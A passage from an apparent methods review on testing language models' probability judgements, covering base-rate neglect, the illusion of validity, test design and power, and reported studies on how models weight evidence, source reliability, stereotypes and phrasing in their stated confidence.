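For an ideal judge, a and b are 0 and d is 1, because confidence matches the correct log-odds and resemblance adds nothing beyond them. For a judge who goes by resemblance alone, d is 0 and b is positive. For a judge who always answers 75%, b and d are 0 and only a is nonzero.

The next table shows what three judges would answer if puzzles had a resemblance score of ln 4 and cycling had a score of 0. The mixed judge has a slope of 0.5 for both resemblance and the correct log-odds.

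| Trait | Chance that the file is correct | Ideal judge | Resemblance alone | Mixed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 90% | 60% | 80% | 71% |
| Puzzles | 20% | 37% | 80% | 60% |
| Cycling | 90% | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Cycling | 20% | 37% | 50% | 43% |

The size of b depends on the scale of the scores, and the judge who goes by resemblance alone has b = 1 here only because of the scale chosen. With other ratings, the tester should therefore report how much confidence changes between weak and strong resemblance. The standard for the slope d is 1 on any scale. The illusion of validity requires both a positive b and a d below 1.

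A single d may not distinguish neglect of base rates from neglect of reliability, so a second regression should separate them. The correct log-odds are the sum of the prior log-odds and the logarithm of the effective likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the description as evidence after allowing for misplaced files. In the example, the effective ratio falls from 4 to 3.5 when 90% of files are correct and to 1.3 when 20% are. An ideal judge has a slope of 1 for both terms. The economist David Grether used a model of this type in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model* (1980) to test the representativeness heuristic, and found that inexperienced or financially unmotivated people ignored base rates, as the psychologists had predicted.

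If a regression includes both the base rate and the full correct log-odds, the tester should expect an ideal judge to have a slope of 1 for the log-odds and 0 for the base rate. The correct log-odds already include the base rate, and *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) notes that two slopes of 1 would count it twice.

Answers of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so Jhang replaced anything outside the range 0.5% to 99.5% with the nearer limit. A tester should repeat the analysis with other limits, because frequent answers of 100% can have a large influence on the slopes.

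A model may also avoid the ends of the scale, which lowers d even if the model doesn't neglect the base rate. The empty description can show whether this is happening. If the slope for the base rate is 0.7 both with and without a description, the model is probably avoiding the ends of the scale. If the slope is 1 without a description and 0.3 with one, the description is causing the neglect.

### How many cases to use

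Replies to the same case are not independent, so confidence intervals should use the case as the unit of analysis. Jhang did this by resampling whole groups of related problems, with all their answers, 5,000 times.

More replies per case reduce the model's random error but not the differences between cases. Suppose the tester measures how much the log-odds fall when the chance that a file is correct drops from 90% to 20%. The correct fall is 0.95. If the size of the fall varies between cases with a standard deviation of s, and the model's replies to one prompt vary with a standard deviation of e, then with k replies per condition the variance of the measured fall is

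s² + 2e² / k

For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of cases needed to detect a departure of Δ from the correct fall is about 7.84 times this variance divided by Δ². If s is 0.4 and e is 0.5, detecting a slope of 0.8 instead of 1 (Δ = 0.19) takes about 145 cases with one reply per condition, 57 with five replies or 38 with 50. Collecting five replies per condition is therefore worthwhile, but beyond that, adding cases usually helps more than adding replies. The real values of s and e should come from a pilot study.

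Noise in the resemblance ratings makes b too small. If one rater's scores have a reliability of ρ (the share of their variance that reflects real differences), the average of k raters has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.4, five raters give a reliability of 0.77 and 20 give 0.93. If resemblance is uncorrelated with the correct log-odds, a true slope of 0.5 will appear as about 0.38 with five raters and 0.47 with 20. If the two are correlated, part of the effect of resemblance will appear in d, and the model will seem to respond to accuracy better than it does. Asking one model for 20 ratings removes its random variation but not any consistent difference between its stereotypes and people's.

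Before collecting the main data, the tester should publish the cases, prompts, regressions and rules for unusable answers. Jhang did most of this in October 2026 and also specified the smallest effects that would matter, such as a change of 0.20 in a slope. Jhang then repeated analyses with missing answers replaced by the least favourable possible values. In one comparison of answer formats, doing this for a single incomplete case reduced a significant difference of 1.6 points (p = .01) to a non-significant 1.1 points (p = .17).

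### Wrong conclusions and how to catch them

#### Treating real evidence as a bias

Confidence can rightly rise with resemblance. In the numerical cases, the regression allows for this by including the correct log-odds. With plain descriptions, the tester can instead compare the effect of resemblance at two levels of reliability. In the example, replacing a worthless description with the love of puzzles should raise the log-odds by 1.25 when 90% of files are correct, but by 0.30 when 20% are. The effect of resemblance therefore shrinks by about three quarters for a sound judge, but stays the same for a judge who goes by resemblance alone.

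#### Mistaking doubt for neglect

A model may respond as if the stated reliability or base rate were false, or treat a warning as an instruction to ignore the evidence. Doubts about what they are told may explain why people use base rates more when they carry out the random draw themselves. Gigerenzer and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 (complete neglect of base rates) to 1 (following Bayes' rule). The score was .63 for students who carried out the draw and .35 for those who only read about it. A model that can run code could likewise choose the file at random itself.

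The tester can also ask the model to estimate how reliable the description is before asking for the prediction. If the prompt gives the reliability as 90% but the model estimates 50%, a prediction of 47% is consistent with that estimate. The error is then in the model's estimate of reliability, not in how it uses the estimate. This question belongs in a separate condition because it may draw the model's attention to reliability.

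*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) used this method with reports about the colour of a chip drawn from one of two urns. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the models had to estimate this rate. Many answers were exactly 50%, which treats a report as worthless, and almost none fell between 50% and 60%. When GPT-5.6 Luna was warned that reports were not always accurate, its average estimate for the reports it used fell only from 83% to 77%. But the share of reports it treated as worthless rose from 34% to 72% for reporters described as Black, and from 13% to 37% for those described as white.

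An average can hide such all-or-nothing behaviour. When half the files are correct, the right answer is 47%. A model that ignores the description half the time, answering 30%, and treats it as certainly correct the other half, answering 63%, will also average 47%. The tester should look at the distribution of answers to each prompt. The cases should leave out race and other sensitive traits unless the test is about them.

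#### Choosing cases that defy the stereotype

If every case describes someone who sounds like a member of the rarer group, a judge who goes by resemblance alone will always look overconfident. For a description that sounds like an engineer, with a likelihood ratio of 4, such a judge might answer 80% every time. This is 17 points too high when 30% of the pool are engineers, but 10 points too low when 70% are. Picking only lawyers who sound like engineers would make even an ideal judge overconfident, because this selection makes the stated base rate false.

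To avoid this, the tester should use each description with both high and low base rates. *When Type 2 Processing Misfires* did this with two lists of problems. Descriptions that conflicted with the base rate in one list agreed with it in the other, so differences between the descriptions could not explain the results. If the test needs actual outcomes, a computer should draw them at random using the calculated probabilities. The tester should also report overconfidence separately for each base rate.

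## What such tests have found in language models

Researchers have tested how language models respond to the base rate, the amount of evidence and the reliability of its source, and whether they rely on stereotypes. Most experiments change only one factor. Several used small open models or models that companies have since replaced, so they show what can go wrong more clearly than how often it goes wrong in current systems.

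### Amount of evidence

A prediction alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. One head in two coin tosses and 20 heads in 40 both suggest a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, but one more head should change the first estimate much more than the second. Li and colleagues therefore measured how much a model's estimate changes when it is given new tosses.

In their test, a model sees n old tosses, with a share π of heads, and then m new tosses, with a share κ of heads. It then estimates the chance of heads. The researchers varied both shares and fitted

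estimate = c + aπ + Sκ

Here a is how much the estimate depends on the old tosses, S is how much it depends on the new ones, and c is a constant. They defined the weight of the old evidence, measured in tosses, as

w = m × a / S

For an ideal observer, the weight equals the number of old tosses. Someone who follows Bayes' rule, and who starts out considering every possible bias of the coin equally likely, gives the estimate

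(nπ + mκ + 1) / (n + m + 2)

The slopes are then a = n / (n + m + 2) and S = m / (n + m + 2), so w = n. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 0.78 and S is 0.195, which gives a weight of 64. If a model's slopes were 0.5 and 0.25, w would be 32, and the model would be treating the 64 old tosses as if there had been only 32. Avoiding extreme answers shrinks a and S by the same factor, so it doesn't affect w.

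Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters and had them answer without reasoning first. The models saw either a record of every old toss or only the totals. They were asked either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how likely the next toss was to be heads. Neither the format nor the question should affect how much weight the old tosses get. The table shows how many tosses the 64 old ones counted as for five of the models.

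| Model | Next 100 tosses, record | Next 100 tosses, summary | Next toss, record | Next toss, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models gave a record the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and a summary the weight of 9 to 151, when the correct weight for both was 64. All nine gave the record too little weight, so new tosses changed their estimates too easily. Some gave the summary too little weight and others gave it too much. Larger models did no better, and the three largest were on average slightly further from 64 than the rest.

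A simpler comparison shows the same problem without a regression. For six of the models, the researchers picked records and summaries of 64 tosses that led to almost the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record as after a summary. Only in Qwen3-32B was the movement about the same for both.

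The number of tosses in a summary also had little effect on the three smallest models. When the total rose from 8 to 64, the weight should have grown eightfold, but it changed by a factor of between 0.7 and 3.5, depending on the model and the question. People in the coin study also underused the total, and eight times as many spins had only about 1.4 times the effect on their log-odds. The comparison is loose, because that study measured confidence in a conclusion and this one measured resistance to new evidence. The weight grew much more in two larger models, fivefold in Qwen3-32B and fifteenfold in Qwen3.8-27B.

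Most of the error disappeared when models wrote the totals down first, as three of the nine did when the researchers let them reason. These models listed the old counts, added the new ones and calculated an answer from the totals. They then gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses came as a summary or a record. If a model miscounted, its answer matched the wrong total. Among three proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both formats a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55% to 73% of the weight of a record. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons before answering, so it may also have worked out the totals first.

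A personality sketch, unlike a series of coin tosses, has no totals that a model can write down. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on evidence in ordinary prose. They gave the models questions with supporting passages or, for arithmetic problems, worked solutions, then removed about half the sentences from this evidence. The table shows how much accuracy and stated confidence fell, in percentage points.

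| Questions | Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | GPT-3.5 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| Science | GPT-4o | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| Trivia | GPT-3.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Trivia | GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Arithmetic | GPT-3.5 | 28.5 | 3.8 |
| Arithmetic | GPT-4o | 19.6 | 3.1 |

Confidence fell by less than 4 points every time, whether accuracy fell by 2 points or 28. The models' confidence seems to have reflected that something was missing, but not how much it mattered. Every question has a correct answer, so the result concerns how well the models' confidence reflects their own limits, not how accurate a model could be. Both models date from early 2024.

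### Reliability of the source

Kim and colleagues also varied how trustworthy the evidence seemed. They wrote pairs of passages that both contained the right answer to a science question. One might cite an authoritative source and the other an anonymous post, or one might describe a controlled experiment and the other a witness's observation. Both models stated higher confidence when given the stronger passage, but they weren't always more accurate. Since even the weaker passages contained the right answer, the study can't show how much confidence should have changed.

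Another of their results more closely resembles an illusion of validity. With no worked solution, GPT-3.5 got 8% of the arithmetic problems right, and its stated confidence was 74%. When the researchers supplied incorrect step-by-step solutions, its accuracy fell to 2% and its confidence rose to 93%. The incorrect explanations apparently made the model more confident. GPT-4o's confidence instead fell from 92% to 88% as its accuracy fell from 24% to 17%.

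Newer models usually give hearsay less weight than established facts. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short description of a photograph, a statement about it, and an extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For example, a problem might describe a woman holding a violin, ask how likely it is that she is about to perform, and add that she is standing in a repair shop. The prompt introduced the extra sentence either as something the model had learned or with the words "Someone said that".

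Jhang tested 15 set-ups, some of which ran the same model in different ways. Information presented as fact moved the models' probabilities in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points. Hearsay had an effect 2 to 9 points smaller in 13 of the set-ups. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, showed no reliable difference. In the seven set-ups that ran locally or through command-line tools, hearsay also moved more answers in the wrong direction, so these models were not just giving the same information less weight. The problems have no correct probabilities, so the study can't show whether the models discounted hearsay enough.

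Jhang cites two other 2026 studies that suggest models often rely on the wrong signs of credibility. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models could barely distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred claims from institutions to claims from individuals or social media, but that this preference reversed when the less credible claim appeared several times, even though repeating a claim adds no evidence.

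In the game with two urns described earlier, Arnold and colleagues asked models which urn a chip came from. Bayes' rule shows how much another participant's report about a second chip from the same urn should affect the answer. Suppose the urns are equally likely beforehand, and 80% of the chips in one are red and 80% of those in the other are blue. A report of a red chip that has an 80% chance of being true should then raise the probability of the mainly red urn to 68%. Full trust in the report would raise it to 80%, and treating the report as equally likely to be true or false would leave it at 50%.

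The models had to estimate how reliable the reports were. The true reliability was always 80%, and the researchers varied only the description of the reporter. They ran 6,600 sessions with ten set-ups of OpenAI and Anthropic models and gave every set-up the same urns, chips and reports.

The models often went to one extreme or the other. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Terra treated the report as completely reliable in 59% of sessions and as worthless in 39%. Its average trust was therefore about 80%, which matches the true rate, but very few of its answers were near 80%. Anyone who checked only the average would have concluded that it judged reliability almost perfectly.

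Descriptions that revealed nothing about honesty also changed how the models used the reports. The models were more likely to treat a report as worthless when told that the reporter was left-handed. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna treated as worthless 46% of reports from people described as Black and 9% of reports from people described as white. When it did use a report, it trusted Black reporters slightly more, at 85% compared with 81%. Claude Opus 5 never treated a report as worthless in 1,320 sessions, but its average trust in these reporters was 86% to 92%, above the true rate.

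Luna's gap between Black and white reporters grew from 21 points at low reasoning effort to 37 points at high effort. Reasoning helped with coin tosses because models could use it to calculate a total, but this prompt contained no information for calculating a reporter's reliability.

### Base rates

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested 12 models from 2022 to 2024 on classic questions about human judgment. They tested base-rate neglect with the engineers-and-lawyers problem, using the original description of Jack, a man who enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. The researchers classed the answers of GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B as rational in all 100 runs. They classed none of Claude 3 Opus's answers as rational, but only 10 matched the usual human error.

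These results are weak evidence that the three successful models use base rates well. This old problem may have been in their training data. The prompt also contained both versions, which made the difference between them obvious, whereas people in the original study saw them separately.

The same study's questions about sample size suggest that success on one problem may not carry over to another. GPT-4 always answered the famous hospital problem correctly. Another problem involved two urns with the same percentage of red beads, one holding 10 beads and the other 100. Drawing 15 beads from the large urn gives a better chance of guessing the majority colour than drawing 9 from the small urn, if each bead is put back before the next draw, but GPT-4 preferred the small urn in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B got the urn problem right every time and the hospital problem right 88% of the time, but failed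 every run of a question about average heights that has the same logic as the hospital problem.

To avoid familiar problems, Laubrock asked six open models whether a person or an AI had written each of several hundred German texts. Laubrock told the models that 20% of the texts were by AI in some prompts and 80% in others. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of AI authorship by ln 16, or 2.77, for any text. If a text gave no clue about its author, the probability should rise from 20% to 80%.

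Before instruction training, the models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. Centred on 50%, the smallest rise would take a probability from 48% to 52%, and the largest from 33% to 67%. After training, five of the six models overreacted, with rises of 3.67 to 10.93, the largest of which would take a probability from 0.4% to 99.6%. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, hardly changed with training and still responded too little.

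However, training made these models' probabilities more extreme in general, so the overreaction doesn't necessarily mean that they weighted base rates more heavily than the texts. The wording of the prompt also mattered, as the increase for Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the prompt gave the share of human texts first. The models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and Laubrock measured token probabilities, which can differ greatly from stated confidence.

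### Stereotypes that point the wrong way

Laubrock also examined which features of a text affected the models' answers. One set contained 300 short chat messages, 61 by students and 239 by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A simple classifier that used word frequencies had a discrimination score of about 89% between the two groups, and people in a separate experiment scored 82%. After instruction training, Gemma 3 12B scored about 28% and Qwen3 8B about 29%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. These models usually rated a student's message as more likely to be AI-written than an AI message.

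The low scores seem to reflect a mistaken idea of how AI writes. Most of the instruction-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and difficult sentences as signs of AI authorship. In this set, the AI messages used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. Some of the AI messages also imitated a student's style and were revised using students' comments on what still sounded artificial. The models judged the versions from before the revision about equally well, which suggests that the revision was not what made the stereotype misleading.

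In a pilot study with the same messages, the confidence ratings of more capable models had better discrimination. Depending on the wording of the prompt, discrimination was 69% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% to 34% for GPT-5.4-mini. Yet none of the four commercial models in the pilot, including Opus 4.6, labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI under any wording.

Lee (2026) tested a stereotype about age in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* Three people had answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. A 17-year-old boy wrote a formal, abstract answer and said he was unsure whether he was happy. A 28-year-old woman wrote about feeling at home, and a 45-year-old man joked about hockey tickets. Six models had to match each answer to one of the three writers and give their confidence. Random matching would be right a third of the time.

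| Model | Correct matches | Mean confidence | Boy's answer matched to an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% |

Three models scored close to or below chance but stated 73% to 88% confidence. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and the most confident, while Claude Fable 5 was by far the most accurate and among the least confident. When Lee combined the results of four versions of the task, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Confidence that followed the stereotype would produce this pattern, because the stereotype leads to the wrong match on these texts.

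The study has only three texts, which Lee chose because they don't fit the stereotype. Formal writing may well come from older writers more often than not, and if so, even a sensible judge would often be wrong about these texts. The 65-point gap between DeepSeek V4's confidence and its accuracy therefore can't show how overconfident it would be about writers in general.

The three matches are not independent either, because two correct matches guarantee the third. Every session is really the same puzzle, so 40 runs measure how consistently a model solves that puzzle. Claude Fable 5's 67% confidence would be exactly right if it could solve two thirds of all such puzzles, even though it looks 27 points underconfident on this one. Lee did not test people, so the puzzle may also be hard for them.

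The models' confidence also depended on how Lee asked for it. In one version, they divided 100% among the three possible writers of each answer. Lee reports the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how spread out they were, which implies that the top probability averaged at most about 73% for DeepSeek V4 and 62% for GPT-4o. When the models gave a single match instead, they stated confidence of 88% and 86%. Both models remained inaccurate, but they looked considerably less overconfident when asked for a distribution.

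Some results suggest that the models could not reliably estimate the boy's age. When Lee gave no list of writers and asked for an age, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 never came within three years of 17 in 42 attempts each. Claude Fable 5 got that close only 26% of the time, so its success at matching probably depended partly on ruling out the other two writers. Its matching accuracy also fell from 94% to 69% when Lee truthfully told it that the answers came from a community-college biology exam.

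### How models differ from people and from one another

People in the experiments mostly gave too little weight to base rates, sample size and the reliability of evidence, but the models erred in both directions. Most of Laubrock's instruction-trained models overreacted to base rates, and the same 64 tosses could get far too much weight from one model and far too little from another. So knowing how people err is not enough to predict how a given model will err.

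Models also vary more than a single label such as "overconfident" suggests. In LifeEval, the slope that measures neglect of attainable accuracy ranged from 0.05 to 1.00. In the happiness study, two OpenAI models released about two years apart differed by 38 points in accuracy and 22 points in confidence. But newer models were not always better, since DeepSeek V4 did no better than the older GPT-4o. In the game with two urns, GPT-5.6 Luna was more likely to treat reports from Black reporters as worthless, but GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same company and generation, was not.

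Reasoning models have a clear advantage over people when a prompt contains all the necessary numbers. Many models can write the numbers down and calculate an answer, as they did with the coin tosses and with the invented problems in the study by Sun and colleagues, whereas people who read the numbers in the cab problem typically neglected the base rate. This advantage is less useful when the evidence is a description, because the model must first judge how informative the description is.

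Most comparisons between people and models are indirect. Bini and colleagues compared models' answers with the most common answers in earlier studies of people, some decades old. Arnold and colleagues are still preparing a version of their game for people. Laubrock's chat messages allow a more direct comparison, because people and models judged the same new texts. People did much better than the small instruction-trained models and about as well as the best commercial model.

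### Whether anyone has varied both factors together

None of the studies reported here varied resemblance and attainable accuracy together, so none of them directly tests for the illusion of validity.

| Study | Variation in resemblance | Limit on accuracy varied | Standard for the right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | None | Number of tosses | Exact |
| Kim and colleagues | None | Completeness and apparent reliability of evidence | Direction only |
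| Jhang | None | Fact or hearsay | Direction only |
| Arnold and colleagues | None, but the reporter's description varied | None (reports were always 80% reliable) | Exact for a given reliability |
| Bini and colleagues | None in the base-rate item | Base rate | Rational or not |
| Laubrock | Natural differences in writing style | Base rate | Exact for the change in log-odds |
| Lee | Three texts that defy a stereotype | None | True writers known, but not attainable accuracy |

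Laubrock came closest, because the models judged texts in different styles under different base rates. But the study did not change a text's style while keeping the strength of its evidence fixed. A style that sounded like AI might have been a real clue in one set of texts and a misleading one in another. The experiment can therefore show that models used the wrong cues and misused the base rate, but not whether a strong stereotype made them ignore it.

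Results from different studies can't fill this gap, because the studies mostly used different models and different kinds of evidence. DeepSeek V4 was highly confident in matches that followed a stereotype about age. In one version of the task, Lee reminded the models that writers may adapt their style to their audience, but no version changed how much the texts could reveal about their writers. If the texts had become less informative, DeepSeek V4 might have lowered its confidence by the right amount, in which case it would have followed a misleading stereotype without showing the illusion of validity.

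## Finding out which cues a model's confidence responds to

A test built around a stereotype uses a cue that people find suggestive, but a language model's confidence may depend on other cues, such as how common the wording is or how closely a question resembles the model's training data. To find these cues, researchers measure which features accompany high confidence, then change those features, or the activity inside the model, and see whether confidence changes too.

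### Familiar wording

Models have probably read many true statements more often than false ones, so familiarity and truth are easy to confuse. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by including fictional places that models have probably read about and places with newly invented names. In statements about where cities are, Llama 3.3 70B gave the object of the sentence an average token probability of 25% when the statement was true and 24% when it was false. The average was 18% for the fictional places and 2% for the places with newly invented names. The paper uses this probability to estimate familiarity, so the figures show that familiarity can vary separately from truth, but not that it raises stated confidence.

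Common words also tend to get higher token probabilities. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports this for LLaDA, a model that fills in missing words instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA's average confidence rose from 68% for the rarest group of tokens to 88% for the most common. But common words may be easier to predict, which would justify the higher confidence. To show that familiarity is a misleading cue, a tester has to vary familiarity while keeping the chance of being right the same.

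### Phrases in the reasoning

Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for phrases that predict confidence. Seven open models reasoned through 21,500 multiple-choice questions. The researchers then added "So, the answer is" and measured the token probability of the chosen option. They fitted

confidence = β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + …

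Each f is how often a phrase of up to five words appears, adjusted for the length of the reasoning. Each β is that phrase's weight. The method penalises large weights, so most become zero and only the most predictive phrases remain.

In several models, "final answer" predicted higher confidence, and "perhaps" and "mistake" predicted lower confidence. Other results are harder to explain. In a small DeepSeek-R1 model based on Qwen, for example, "perhaps" predicted lower confidence but "option perhaps answer" predicted higher confidence.

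A regression like this can't show that the phrases affect confidence. A hard question may make a model both write "really stuck" and be unsure of its answer. Reasoning that contains "final answer" has often already named the option, which is enough to raise that option's token probability. Many of the strongest phrases for GPT-oss were fragments of the markers that separate its reasoning from its answer.

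A phrase is a misleading cue only if it affects confidence more than accuracy. Ozaki and colleagues therefore ran a second regression to predict accuracy, and most of the phrases they list had a weight of zero in it. However, for the small DeepSeek model, this regression did no better than chance for four of the five phrase lengths, so the zeros may mean only that the regression failed.

To test whether phrasing affects confidence, the researchers told the models either to avoid or to use the five phrases that best predicted high confidence. In the first case they also described the models as prone to overconfidence, and in the second as prone to underconfidence. In another version, they asked the models to avoid the phrases without mentioning overconfidence. The table shows ECE in percentage points.

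| Model | No instruction | Avoid phrases, told overconfident | Avoid phrases only | Use phrases, told underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen) | 33.4 | 31.8 | 32.3 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen3) | 19.8 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.7 |
| Nemotron | 41.5 | 33.4 | 40.4 | 40.9 |
| Phi-4 | 19.9 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.9 |
| GPT-oss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 19.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32.9 | 20.5 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
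| Phi-4 mini | 28.5 | 12.8 | 19.6 | 13.2 |

The table gives only weak support for Ozaki and colleagues' conclusion that the phrases affect confidence. If the phrases made models overconfident, using them should have raised ECE, but it lowered ECE in five of the seven models. Nemotron's ECE fell by 8 points when the instruction mentioned overconfidence and by only 1 point when it didn't, so most of the 8-point drop probably came from mentioning overconfidence.

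ECE also depends on accuracy. When the DeepSeek model based on Qwen3 avoided the phrases, its accuracy rose from 76% to 83%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was the sum of its accuracy and its ECE, and rose from about 96% to 99%. In that case, its calibration improved because its accuracy rose more than its confidence. Phi-4 mini's ECE fell by 15 points when it used the phrases, but its accuracy fell from 66% to 25%, about the level of guessing.

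The researchers also had models avoid randomly chosen phrases, to check whether the choice of phrases mattered. Avoiding them lowered accuracy in every model, by up to 47 points, so this check can't show what happens when a model avoids harmless phrases and otherwise reasons as before.

A better intervention made the phrases less likely as the model wrote, without instructing it about confidence. This lowered ECE in several models and generally left accuracy unchanged. But suppressing a phrase may also change the reasoning that follows. A more direct test would add or delete a phrase in finished reasoning and measure how much confidence in the same answer changes.

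### Tracing stated confidence inside a model

Researchers can also examine the components of a model that produce its confidence rating. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models with about 3 billion parameters each. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one in the model's earlier reply and asked for the rating again.

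They measured the model's preference for high ratings as

S = average score of high ratings − average score of low ratings

Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities. The high ratings were six numbers from 70 to 99, and the low ratings were six from 0 to 30. To estimate how much each connection between components contributed to S, the researchers replaced the answer and measured how much the signal along the connection changed. They then multiplied that change by how sensitive S was to the signal.

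The important components were mostly in the models' middle and later layers. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than 500,000, reduced S by 74% to 79%. This is good evidence that these connections help produce high ratings, because the researchers changed them directly.

It is less clear what the components respond to. Zhao and colleagues tried other replacements for one model and one set of trivia questions. In one example, the model had wrongly answered that Henry Feilden was an architect.

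| Replacement | Example | Average change in S |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | Political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | Board game | −8.68 |

Replacing the model's mistake with a different mistake lowered S almost as much as replacing it with the correct answer. In these cases, confidence depended on whether the model had chosen the answer, and barely on whether the answer was correct. All four replacements appeared in the model's own reply, so the drop can't come from presenting the answer as someone else's.

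But the researchers had selected cases in which the model was confidently wrong and inserting the correct answer lowered its confidence. A model that assigns high confidence to one wrong answer will probably assign lower confidence to most alternatives, including the right one. When the researchers traced cases in which inserting the correct answer raised confidence, none of the ten most important components matched the original ten. The study therefore doesn't show that stated confidence is generally unaffected by whether an answer is correct.

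Reducing the influence of the original ten components improved calibration on the full set of questions. In Qwen2.5 3B, ECE on the trivia questions fell from 49 to 11 points. This confirms that the components affect stated confidence. But an overconfident model's ECE can improve just because all its ratings fall, so the improvement doesn't show that the ratings became more sensitive to whether an answer was correct. It also doesn't show which features of a question had made the model confident.

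### Whether confidence affects behaviour

A misleading cue matters more if the confidence it produces changes what a model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 1,000 questions with four possible answers, then asked them again with a fifth option, declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 57% of the time. Its token probabilities from the first round were a much better predictor of which questions it would decline than the difficulty of the questions was. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its calibrated confidence was about 77%.

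Prediction alone doesn't show cause, so the researchers changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference in activity between high-confidence and low-confidence cases, then added or subtracted this difference while the model responded to new questions. The model declined 28% of questions without the change. It declined 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

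However, their measure of confidence included the probability of declining:

margin = highest probability of a real answer − probability of declining

Gemma always chose the most likely option, so it declined whenever this margin was negative. The researchers used the margin to select the high-confidence and low-confidence cases, and used changes in it to measure how much of the effect came from confidence, which they put at 67%. Pushing the model directly towards or away from declining could have produced much the same results. Calculating the difference in activity from the first round, when the model couldn't decline, would be more convincing.

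The experiment shows that a model can become much more willing to answer without becoming more accurate. Gemma answered 34% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 93% under the strongest push towards high confidence, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59% to 54%. In a separate study, Kumaran found that the internal activity related to whether a model would answer was almost independent of the activity related to whether its answer was right.

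### Confidence in fabricated answers

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports that models are most confident when they make things up. It gives discrimination scores of 28% to 36% for the stated confidence of four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Scores this far below 50% would make confidence useful in reverse, because trusting the less confident answer would be right 64% to 72% of the time.

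The paper gives too little information to support this claim. It doesn't report the confidence scale or a separate score for each model, and its list of measured signals leaves out stated confidence. The only calculation of discrimination it describes compares 100 answerable questions with 100 unanswerable ones, such as questions about people who don't exist, rather than right answers with wrong ones. Suppose a model answers every answerable question correctly with 80% confidence and says with 95% confidence that each made-up person doesn't exist. It would score 0% despite always being right.

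The models responded correctly 75.8% of the time overall. Even if they got every answerable question right, they must have responded correctly to more than half of the unanswerable ones. A comparison between the two kinds of question would therefore count many correct refusals as fabrications.

Other evidence suggests that models are often very confident in fabrications, though on average slightly less than in correct responses. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested citations of European and Saudi data protection law. Average stated confidence was 91% for fabricated citations, 95% for correct responses and 84% for incorrect ones. Many errors were close to the truth. When models cited the wrong article of the Saudi law in reply to an answerable question, the cited article was within three articles of the right one 40% of the time.

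In the study by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence tracked accuracy very well on trivia. But among the 100 claims they checked in biographies, stated confidence was only modestly higher for claims the evidence supported than for claims it contradicted. The type of question may therefore matter more than any general tendency to be confident in fabrications.

### Image classifiers and unfamiliar inputs

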